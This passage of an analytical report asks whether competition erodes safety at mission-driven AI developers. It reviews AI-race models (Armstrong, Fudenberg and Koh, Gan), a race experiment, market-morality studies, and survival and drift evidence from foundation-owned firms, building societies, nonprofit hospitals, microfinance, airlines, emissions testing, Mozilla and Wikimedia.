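In a simplified version, teams can develop safely or unsafely, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast but carries some risk of losing everything. The first team to finish takes a large prize, and teams that tie share it. If two safe teams compete, each expects half a prize per unit of time. If two unsafe teams compete, they finish sooner, so each expects 0.75 of a prize per unit of time, multiplied by the chance of not losing everything. Both teams therefore do better if both develop safely than if both develop unsafely, as long as the risk is above one in three.

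But the risk has to rise well past that point before safe development spreads. Suppose half the teams are unsafe and the other half start out safe and then copy their opponent. When the two types meet, the unsafe team wins the whole prize because of its head start. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, the unsafe teams earn more until the risk reaches 78%. Between 33% and 78%, imitation of the higher earners moves the population towards unsafe development, even though every team would earn more if all were safe. Below 33%, a rule that forced everyone to be safe would make the teams themselves worse off.

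In this kind of model, a strategy disappears when the firms using it switch to another, so firms converge without any of them being eliminated. The model leaves out firms that keep a strategy because they believe in it.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes AGI more likely to be catastrophic once it arrives.

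When the number of firms in the model passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could account for executives who warn about AI while spending billions on it and asking for rules that bind everyone. Executives who only want to sound responsible would behave in much the same way, so this behaviour doesn't confirm the model.

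More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in the model, but their effect on catastrophic risk changes direction at the same critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because each firm can afford more safety work alongside its research. Also in the model, if a careful firm can convince its rivals that it has committed to caution, they should slow down too, as in the two-team example above.

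Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled competitors that divide their spending between performance and safety. When the competitors are alike, more expensive computing power makes them safer only if performance grows faster than safety as spending rises. Subsidizing a competitor that takes safety much more seriously than the others typically lowers the overall risk, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful often raises it.

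That result complicates the case for investing in a safety-focused developer on the grounds that it is better than the alternatives. The investment also makes the race closer or faster, and a modest difference in care may not make up for that. The case therefore depends heavily on how much more careful the developer is, which can't be determined from the model.

### Rivals that can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't react. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and each can see what the other has done. Both firms care only about profit.

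A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below it. If that firm goes above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with the threshold.

Suppose the threshold rises half as fast as a firm can race, and that each unit of capability adds 2 to the growth of a firm's profits and takes 1 from its rival's. If both firms slow to the threshold's speed, each gives up growth of ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5, because its rival's slowdown partly compensates it. If one slows down alone, it gives up ½ × 2 = 1. These two figures are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result, measured against the effective rate of disaster from racing:

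- Below 0.5, the danger is too small to justify slowing down, and the firms can't keep up joint pacing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 1, pacing can last, but permanent racing can't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a rate of 0.9. A firm slightly ahead of its rival considers slowing down. If the rival paces once it has caught up, both are safe from then on. If the rival races regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down temporarily, compared with 0.3448 by racing. This difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep two firms racing when both would prefer to pace.

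Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm that paced would give up less growth. If the threshold rose at 90% of racing speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

These firms care only about profit, yet they may still hold back. So a developer that came to behave exactly like its rivals wouldn't necessarily become reckless, provided the danger to its own profits was large and visible enough. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier. The model contains only two firms and neither can go bankrupt, so a leader that waits for its rival loses its lead but stays in the race.

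Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, the firm can race in private and build a lead before its rival responds. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead. In the middle range, when the maximum disaster rate also stays below the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators track a firm's internal research, an arrangement similar to the access that Amodei promised in September 2026.

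Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because how a firm can use the information depends on whether it can respond later. A firm that chooses only once can use it only to judge how far to cut its own safety. If it can respond later, it can also threaten to race if its rival does, which helps deter both from racing. AI developers make many decisions over several years, so transparency is more likely to help. But a developer that thinks the next model will decide the race is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' teams, which choose only once.

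### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much each incentive contributes to racing. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time at each stage but also prolongs exposure to dangerous models.

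The figures in Gan's main scenario come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three developers to maximise their joint payoff, they would put in 0.06%, take 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe.

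To break the incentive into parts, Gan asked how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, before a developer accepts it. Under the common rule, a developer requires a reduction of 0.25%, because of ordinary impatience for profit. A racing developer requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from the same impatience, 0.5 from each developer counting only its own third of the risk it adds, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for commercial leadership.

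The contest thus makes up about 94% of the difference between racing and the common rule. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gan assumed how fast the developers race and then set the strength of the contest to produce that speed. The contest's share is therefore whatever the other two motives couldn't explain.

Gan's second method compares chances of catastrophe. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If each developer first has to count all the risk it adds, that change alone lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger is three times as tempted by the prize.

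| Contest's share of the improvement | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

So the contest is the larger cause of racing if AI is very dangerous, but on average the smaller one at a 25% risk. Below a risk of about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed speed with any positive contest strength, because impatience and uncounted risk alone would make the developers go faster. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5–10%, but these aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a full-speed race.

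Gan's figures for one developer's restraint are more relevant to Anthropic. If only one of the three developers adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Less drastic restraint has a similar relative effect. If one developer cuts its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three adopt that limit.

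Gan doesn't report how restraint affects the developer that practices it, but the effect can be calculated from the formulas. With a 10% share, the developer finishes about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 19%. With a 0.06% share, it finishes about four years after them, and its chance is about 1%. Even then it keeps a business worth a third as much as the prize, because Gan assumes every developer gets one regardless of when it finishes. No developer can be eliminated under this assumption, unlike in the previous section's example, where a firm that couldn't pay for the next model dropped out.

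Without bankruptcy, the expected payoff for the developer with a 10% share in Gan's main scenario is within about 3% of what it would get by racing, even if it shows moderate restraint. Restraint lowers its chance of winning the prize but also lowers the chance that a catastrophe destroys its business, and these effects nearly cancel out. If the risk of catastrophe were lower, restraint would protect the developer less and reduce its payoff more.

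In the model, without a limit on speed, developers offset some of the benefit of extra safety work by racing harder. If all three raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the risk falls only to 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, lets each company set its own speed, so Gan expects it to slow the race little.

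### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play such a race for money, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company. In every round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

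Each unsafe choice added to the risk of a "setback" that wiped out the winner's earnings from the game. For someone who always chose unsafe development, this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It was proportionally lower for people who mixed their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people facing the 90% maximum would play more safely than those facing 60%. They also expected people's general taste for gambles, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices.

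Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time at the lowest risk level and 56% of the time at each of the two higher levels. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate. Participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices.

The prize rules may explain why the 90% risk didn't deter people more, because they made some unsafe play a very good bet even in the most dangerous group. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays safe, a participant who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 of the experiment's currency units. A participant who chooses unsafe development once wins outright, faces only a 10% risk of a setback, and earns an expected 99 units.

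The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found in the data was that participants copied their opponents. If an opponent had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a participant would do so next were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This fits the conditional strategies in evolutionary models. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the broad pattern of results with a model of four strategies, two of which copy the opponent's last choice.

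The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. After participants had themselves chosen unsafe development, the relationship reversed, and those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. Unsafe choices also put people ahead, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

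The rules also gave people who were losing a reason other than fear to choose unsafe development. Only winners could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could take the higher payment each round at no risk. A real developer that has fallen behind still faces risk, because its unsafe model can cause an accident and bring lawsuits.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. Participants' choices also couldn't harm outsiders. The copying result is the most useful one for AI, since it suggests that when one developer visibly lapses, others may do the same. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that this result is only an association, because each choice also reflects everything earlier in the game.

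### Markets, mice and other people's money

Economists have tested whether markets and competition make people behave worse towards outsiders. The most famous experiment, reported in *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), gave several hundred participants in Germany the chance to earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. When people decided alone, 46% accepted €10. When a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, and in a larger market 76% were.

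The large rise from 46% to 72% may not be an effect of markets. People who decided alone chose once, while the traders had several rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, reproduced the original pattern, then added groups to test the two explanations separately. They concluded that repetition, rather than trading, had weakened people's restraint. If so, a developer that faces the same temptation every few months might eventually give in even without a rival.

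In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Bartling, Weber and Yao built a market closer to the situation of a safety-focused company. Sellers in a Swiss laboratory could make a product cheaply but take money from a third person by doing so, or pay more to avoid the harm. Many sellers kept choosing the harmless version, and many buyers paid extra for it. Adding competition among sellers did not generally change this. Harmful production was considerably more common in China, although participants there showed as much concern for others as the Swiss participants did when choosing outside the market. In both countries, people showed less concern for others in the market than when they made a similar choice alone.

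This is some evidence against the view that customers pay only for their own safety. But the buyers could see exactly who would suffer and how much, whereas a company choosing an AI model can't see whom a safeguard might protect.

Because a single experiment tests only one set-up, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and Moral Behavior*, invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They received 95 designs, picked 45 at random and assigned 18,123 online participants among them. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of people would do the right thing without competition, an effect of that size means about 46% would with it.

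The results varied between the 45 designs by much more than chance would explain, so a researcher who ran just one could easily have concluded that competition does serious damage or none at all. This is a reason to trust the small average more than the dramatic result with the mice, and to put little weight on any single number from the AI race experiment.

### From participants to companies

The sums in these experiments are tiny, and someone who gives up £2 to play safe might not give up £2 billion. Larger stakes increase the temptation to take risks, but they also bring lawyers, regulators, journalists and employees who may resign, none of whom appear in a 20-minute online game. So it is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate how much competition changes a company's conduct.

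Experiments also differ from real companies in how people get their roles. Experimenters assign roles at random so that they can identify causes, whereas Anthropic's founders chose theirs. The founders left OpenAI over safety, so they probably started out more committed to it than the average participant. On the other hand, people who rise to the top of fast-growing companies may be unusually competitive. Studies of real organisations capture both kinds of selection, but this makes it harder to show that competition caused a difference.

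Participants also can't fail in the way a company can, because they collect their payment however badly they do against their rivals. A small average shift in conduct could still matter a great deal in an industry where careless firms grow and careful ones close, because selection would add to it year after year. No experiment described here included such selection, so the small effect that Huber and colleagues found is an estimate of how competition changes the conduct of participants who all stay in the game.

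## Statistics on mission-driven organisations in other industries

Studies of real organisations include failures and takeovers, but their results need careful reading. The reasons a founder leaves a company to a foundation, or a town sets up a nonprofit hospital, usually also affect how long the organisation lasts and how it behaves.

### Survival of firms owned by foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a business, usually because the founder gave it the shares. Nobody owns the foundation, so nobody can demand dividends from it or get rich by selling the company. Foundations control the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the German optics company Carl Zeiss, and Denmark has enough foundation-owned firms for statistical comparisons.

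*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other Danish companies, using accounts from 2003 to 2012. It estimates that 30% of foundation-owned firms survive past the age of 40, against 10% of the others. It counts firms that disappeared in mergers as non-survivors, so the figures reflect some losses of independence as well as closures.

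Part of that gap exists because a founder might hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. But among firms that had already reached 30, 80% of the ordinary ones were gone by the age of 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. Even this comparison probably favours foundations, because founders are unlikely to set one up to own a company that is about to fail.

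The foundation-owned firms were also much larger, with 817 employees on average against 38. After adjustment for size, industry and profitability, Thomsen and colleagues' results imply that a foundation-owned firm's odds of disappearing in a given year were 36% lower than other firms', and 58% lower among large firms. They were 29% lower than family firms', but that difference could easily be due to chance. The advantage may therefore come from having a patient owner who keeps control, whether or not that owner is a foundation. If so, the founders' special share might do as much for Anthropic's independence as its trust does.

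Foundation-owned firms also rely less on debt. Their owners' capital, as a share of assets, was 11 percentage points higher than in comparable firms, which fits Dutta and Radner's model of firms that survive by keeping earnings in reserve. There is little sign here that protected control shelters bad managers, as Hart and Zingales worried it would. Managers normally left foundation-owned firms less often than other firms, but this difference disappeared after a year of losses, except among large firms.

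The study is weaker evidence about safety-focused developers than the survival figures suggest. Thomsen and colleagues left out foundations that put charity before business, and the main goal of an industrial foundation is to preserve its company. So the results show that owners who want a company to last often succeed, but not what happens when owners give up revenue to protect strangers. Some of the study's funders also had an interest in its results. A *Corrigendum* by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to pay for the research.

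Foundation-owned companies differ from AI developers most in how they fund their growth. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits research-heavy industries with long horizons, but only companies that can pay for much of their growth from their own cash flow. Anthropic has relied on outside investors. Foundation ownership is also very rare. In a review published by Carlsbergfondet, the foundation behind the brewer Carlsberg, Thomsen roughly estimates that there are 4,300 independent foundation-owned companies worldwide, or 0.002% of all companies. This is partly because the United States heavily penalises foundations that control 20% or more of a business. Still, the few founders who choose this form are probably unusual, and their companies might have lasted under other forms of ownership too.

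### British building societies

Building societies are British lenders owned by their savers and borrowers. They take deposits and lend the money to home buyers. After Parliament loosened the rules in the 1980s, ten societies gave up this mutual ownership. According to the *List of demutualised building societies* from the BSA, their trade association, banks took over four of them directly and the other six became banks with their own shareholders.

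| Society | Became a bank | Lost its independence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | July 1989 | November 2004 | Santander bought it |
| Alliance & Leicester | April 1997 | October 2008 | Santander bought it |
| Halifax | June 1997 | 2001 | It merged with Bank of Scotland, and Lloyds later took over the merged group |
| Woolwich | July 1997 | October 2000 | Barclays bought it |
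| Northern Rock | October 1997 | February 2008 | The government nationalised it |
| Bradford & Bingley | December 2000 | September 2008 | The government nationalised its mortgages, and its savings accounts went to Santander |

None of the ten converted building societies is independent today. A comment piece in The Independent pointed out that none got through the financial crisis on its own, but the crisis explains only some of the cases. Barclays had bought Woolwich, and Santander had bought Abbey National, in ordinary takeovers years earlier.

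Many societies that stayed mutual also disappeared, mostly through mergers with one another, and the number of societies fell from more than 100 to around 50 over about fifteen years. If each of the six new banks had also had an even chance of staying independent, the chance of all six losing their independence would have been 1 in 64. That figure overstates the evidence, because the 2008 crisis hit several of them at once.

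The law also made part of this difference likely from the start, because anyone with enough money can bid for a bank's shares, while a mutual has no such shares to buy. The building societies are therefore better evidence for Hart and Zingales's point about takeovers than for the idea that a mission makes a lender stronger. They do count against the simple version of the elimination claim, that giving up a mission to grow is the safer choice.

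Building societies are weaker evidence on whether an AI developer can stay at the frontier. Many of the largest societies converted, and a mutual can remain a healthy local lender without matching the biggest banks. An AI developer with similarly modest ambitions would keep its independence but would not be at the frontier. Mortgage lending also changes slowly, and borrowers can compare interest rates much more easily than a business can compare how two AI models will behave in an emergency.

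### How nonprofit hospitals survive

American hospitals offer the largest body of evidence, because nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals have competed in the same cities for more than half a century. *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007) reported that slightly under two-thirds of general hospitals in metropolitan areas were nonprofits, and that ownership shares had been fairly stable since the late 1980s. The for-profit share has grown somewhat in recent decades, but competition has not eliminated the nonprofits.

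Nonprofits have financial and legal advantages over for-profits, however. They pay no tax on profits or property, receive donations and government grants, and can borrow cheaply with tax-exempt bonds. State law also protects many of them from takeover. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) found that hospital systems acquired 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year, and that the rate for comparable nonprofits was about two percentage points lower. If those rates held for ten years, 61% of the for-profits and 75% of the nonprofits would not be acquired. Among hospitals with poor finances, nonprofits were half as likely as for-profits to be acquired.

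More than half of the gap in takeovers came from government oversight, such as rules that require buyers to get approval from the state's attorney general. Lewellen and colleagues separated the effect of oversight from other causes by comparing hospitals in local markets that cross state borders and by using changes in the attorney general's political party. They also found that some badly performing nonprofits closed where approval was harder to get, so protecting a nonprofit from takeover can lead to its closure instead.

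A safety-focused developer organised as a public benefit corporation does not get the tax exemption or grants that hospitals get from the state, so it would have to earn the equivalent from customers or raise it from investors.

### Nonprofit hospitals with for-profit neighbours

If the convergence claim holds for hospitals, nonprofits should act more like for-profits in markets with more for-profits. Horwitz and Nichols tested this with annual surveys of American general hospitals outside rural areas from 1988 to 2005. They sorted 45 medical services by profitability and compared nonprofits in markets where for-profits had more than 15% of the business with those in markets where for-profits had less than 10%.

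Nonprofits with many for-profit rivals were 4.8 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery, which was very profitable, and 5.8 points more likely to offer MRI scans. They were 5.9 points less likely to offer HIV/AIDS treatment and 6.0 points less likely to offer emergency psychiatric care, both of which usually lost money. These differences are noticeable but modest, and most nonprofits would have made the same choice about any one service in either kind of market.

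Location might explain this pattern instead. For-profit chains may open hospitals where residents are well insured, and any hospital there would do more heart surgery. Horwitz and Nichols adjusted for detailed census data on income, age and employment, and got similar results when they used each market's mix of hospitals at the start of the period. But when they compared each metropolitan area only with itself over time, the results supported their finding only weakly, partly because the mix of hospitals in a city changes little.

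Home health care and skilled nursing provide a better check because their profitability changed. Both earned good profits from about 1993 to 1997, until the government cut what it paid for them. During the profitable years, nonprofits with many for-profit rivals were more likely than other nonprofits to offer these services. After the payment cuts, nonprofits with many for-profit rivals also reduced the services more sharply than other nonprofits did. A fixed difference between cities can't easily explain both patterns.

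For-profit rivals did not significantly change the nonprofits' operating margins. Horwitz and Nichols think this fits a nonprofit that wants to provide as much care as it can afford. When for-profit rivals take the most profitable patients, the nonprofit's old mix of services starts to lose money, so it adds heart surgery and drops psychiatric care to balance its budget. On this account, the hospital behaves more like its rivals even though its managers' aims haven't changed. A safety-focused developer could change in the same way if it paid for its next model by taking on lucrative work it would otherwise refuse.

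Duggan (2002), *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals*, found a similar pattern in California after the state began paying large sums to hospitals that treated many poor patients. Nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded significantly more strongly to the payments than other nonprofits did, and differences in financial constraints did not explain this. An earlier version of the paper also found that the make-up of nonprofits' boards varied with the number of for-profits nearby, which Duggan took as a sign that competition makes nonprofits more profit-oriented.

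In this case, though, responding to money meant treating more people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. An organisation that has become more sensitive to profit will do more good if someone pays it to, but will drop that work when the payments stop. This result is fairly encouraging for people who want binding rules or subsidies for AI safety, but less so for anyone relying on a developer's character.

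In a study for the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, Simpson and Shin found that nonprofit hospitals charge higher prices when they have more market power. So a nonprofit that faces little competition won't necessarily use that freedom to benefit its patients.

For-profit and nonprofit hospitals still differ in some ways. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71% of nurses in for-profit hospitals said staffing levels were unsafe, compared with 54% in nonprofits. Nurses in for-profits were also more likely to report burnout (53% compared with 44%). The for-profits in that sample had much higher operating margins. They were also less often large teaching hospitals, which could account for some of the gap in nurses' responses.

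*Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that heart-attack patients at for-profit hospitals had a slightly lower death rate during their first stay (6.26% against 6.53%) but more unplanned readmissions in the month after discharge.

### Hospitals that become for-profit

When a hospital changes its legal form, it can be compared with its own past, which is closer to judging it by its earlier promises than comparing it with rivals would be. According to Healio's (2014) summary, a 2014 study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha of Harvard matched 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not. Total margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 points at the others. Conversion made no detectable difference to the quality of care, death rates or the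 proportion of poor or minority patients.

Jha concluded in the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014) that worrying about legal form "is a distraction" from improving care. But older studies of conversions in the 1990s generally found higher margins but also higher mortality, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*

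In *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024) dispute the earlier result on poor patients. They argue that simple comparisons mislead because hospitals usually convert after years of bad finances. A new owner's money might improve a hospital while the profit motive makes it worse, and the two effects could cancel out. To separate these effects, they used state laws that make conversion harder, for instance by requiring an official's approval. They argue that these laws affect how a hospital treats patients only by changing how likely it is to convert.

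They studied 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, of which 509 converted to for-profit status, and found that converting reduced spending on emergency rooms, the number of days Medicaid patients spent in hospital, and the provision of social workers. It increased the number of intensive-care beds for surgery, which is profitable. Nonprofits near a converted hospital then saw more emergency patients, so some of the burden moved to organisations that had kept their mission.

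The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. A one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of being for-profit lowered emergency spending by an estimated $55,000 per bed, but average spending was only about $40,000, so a typical hospital could not have cut that much. Herpfer and colleagues suggest that the hospitals most affected by the laws were in financial trouble, which may have magnified the effect. Like Joynt's team, they found no link between conversion and local death rates.

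Conversion also raised the chance that the board included someone with a business or law degree, by about 27 percentage points, and lowered the chance that it included a doctor, by about 38. These changes could matter, since Glenn's *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care* found that nonprofit hospitals run by executives without clinical training responded more strongly to financial incentives. Those incentives rewarded quality, so the stronger response was not necessarily bad for patients.

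Herpfer and colleagues found, surprisingly, that conversion to for-profit status did not significantly raise hospitals' overall profits. The hospitals cut unprofitable services, largely ones that nonprofits must provide to keep their tax exemption, such as an emergency room open to everyone. But they also lost their tax breaks, donations and grants. In an article from the Darden School of Business, where he teaches, Herpfer said that after counting those benefits "the whole thing looks like a wash".

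That suggests nonprofit hospitals keep an expensive part of their mission because the state pays for it and can withdraw the money. Their charters and boards may contribute, but this evidence can't show how well they would work without that funding. Anthropic's public benefit status, in contrast, doesn't require the company to provide specific services.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2015) reports that Texas once required hospitals to spend 4% of net patient care on charity. Some hospitals raised their spending and others lowered it, and total charity care fell. A legal minimum for AI safety could have the same effect if developers that now exceed the minimum come to treat it as sufficient.

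An important similarity between hospitals and AI developers is that buyers have trouble judging what they get. Both need expensive equipment, but a hospital can fall a few years behind on scanners and keep its patients, most of whom want care close to home. Government programmes and insurers also set much of its income. An AI developer has less protection from its rivals, so the modest convergence among hospitals may understate the pressure it faces.

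### Mission drift in microfinance

Microfinance institutions make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities and later sought commercial funding, and critics accused them of "mission drift", or moving towards richer customers. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) looked for this in eleven years of data on lenders in many countries. Its main measure was average loan size, because poorer people usually borrow less, but it also examined lending to women and to people in rural areas.

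Average loan size had not grown across the industry, but lenders with higher average profits tended to make larger loans, as did lenders with higher costs. The link with costs matters more for the convergence claim, because small loans are expensive to administer. A lender with high costs has to lend more to each customer to cover them, whatever its founders wanted.

Loan size is an imperfect measure because a lender's average also rises when its original customers prosper and borrow more, which would be a success for the mission. The data came from lenders that specialist agencies had rated, and these are probably better run than unrated lenders. Subsidies may also have let some lenders serve poor customers for longer than their own income would have allowed.

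The comparison with AI is loose. A microfinance lender can operate with little capital and old technology, and its borrowers can judge a loan fairly well by its price and terms. Its mission is to help its customers, whereas a safety-focused developer also promises to protect people who aren't its customers.

### Profits, rivals and safety

Most of the studies so far compare organisations by their legal form. Two well-known studies directly examine how financial pressure and competition affect conduct in industries where nearly every firm seeks a profit.

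*Profitability and Product Quality* (Nancy Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers. This fits with the idea that firms short of money cut back on maintenance and training. But poor management could also cause both low profits and accidents, and small airlines may have flown more difficult routes.

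Airlines, like frontier AI developers, need a lot of capital and sell something whose safety customers can't easily check. But aviation technology was changing much more slowly, and government inspectors enforced detailed rules throughout. Crashes also kill an airline's passengers and frighten away others. If thin profits weakened safety even under those conditions, they could do more damage where the people harmed aren't customers and the rules are looser. That makes a careful developer's financial health part of its safety, which counts against the idea that a company becomes safer by caring less about money.

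The vehicle emissions study is more worrying for those who hope customers will pay companies to be careful. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million inspections at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

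Some of this could reflect where stations open, since areas with many garages may also have newer or better-kept cars. The state also limited prices. A station that couldn't attract drivers with a cheaper test could still offer an easier one, so competition might have done less harm if stations could have competed on price.

Car emissions testing is very different from frontier AI in that it takes little capital, the technology hardly changes, and drivers know at once whether they got the result they wanted. The incentives are more alike. The driver pays for the test and benefits from leniency, while everyone else breathes the exhaust. An AI developer faces similar pressure to be lenient when customers prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. So does an outside evaluator if the developer can choose among several and pays the one it picks.

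## Technology firms and nonprofits outside AI: who lasted and who did not

Histories of individual organisations can partly show how an organisation comes to drop a principle or lose its market, which averages across hospitals or lenders leave out. The seven organisations in this section each had a publicly known principle, a strong rival and a well-documented outcome. They differed in where their money came from and who controlled them.

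### Nonprofits that still run their own services

The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns the company that develops the Firefox web browser, so no outside shareholder has a vote. Mozilla believes no single company should control how people use the web, so it bears the expense of maintaining its own browser engine, Gecko, which turns a site's code into a page on the screen. Microsoft gave up its own engine and built its Edge browser on Google's free code. Mozilla describes Gecko as the only engine still competing with Google's and Apple's.

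Firefox's share of web use peaked at 32.21% in November 2009, and Google's Chrome overtook it two years later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's Done It*. Using data from the same tracker, TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Firefox's share in September 2026 was 6.11% on desktop computers and 2.8% across all devices. The desktop figure is the fairer comparison because few people browsed on phones in 2009.

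Data sources differ on whether Firefox's decline has stopped. *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam* (Cubbins, 2026) gives a desktop share of 5.64% for November 2026, which a Mozilla employee compared with 4.26% a year earlier. But data from the internet company Cloudflare show Firefox's desktop share falling from 8.04% to 7.40% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Mozilla's income rose over the same period. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014* lists $323 million in royalties for 2014, and Mozilla reports $658.5 million in Firefox-related income for 2024. Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine and also makes Firefox's biggest rival. Mozilla's finance chief testified in 2025 that Firefox brings in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that 85% of this comes from Google, as Tech Issues Today reported. Google therefore supplies about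 three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue.

Mozilla tried another arrangement from 2014 to 2017, when it made Yahoo the default search engine. Some users switched back to Google and others left Firefox altogether. A court ruled in September 2025 that Google could keep making the payments, but American competition authorities have appealed. In August 2026, Mozilla warned the appeals court that a ban on the payments might force it out of the browser market, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026). Mozilla has an obvious interest in saying so, and its reserves of about $1.4 billion could cover two years of spending at the level planned for 2026 with no income.

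Mozilla has become a little more like its competitors, judged by its earlier promises. It moved into online advertising, and in February 2025 it deleted a promise on its website never to sell users' data, explaining that some laws define a sale very broadly. OSnews calls its advertising and AI efforts "deeply unpopular". But Mozilla has kept its own browser engine, Gecko, and users can turn the AI features off. Fewer than 10% of Firefox's engineers work on AI, according to RTTNews' *Firefox Redesign Targets Broader Audience As Mozilla Pushes Beyond Privacy-Focused Users* (2026).

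The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has changed less. It holds that knowledge should be free to everyone, and Wikipedia carries no advertising even though it is one of the most visited sites in the world. Volunteers write the articles and choose some of the foundation's trustees. Wikipedia also outlasted well-funded commercial competitors. Microsoft closed its encyclopedia, Encarta, in 2009, and Google closed Knol in 2012.

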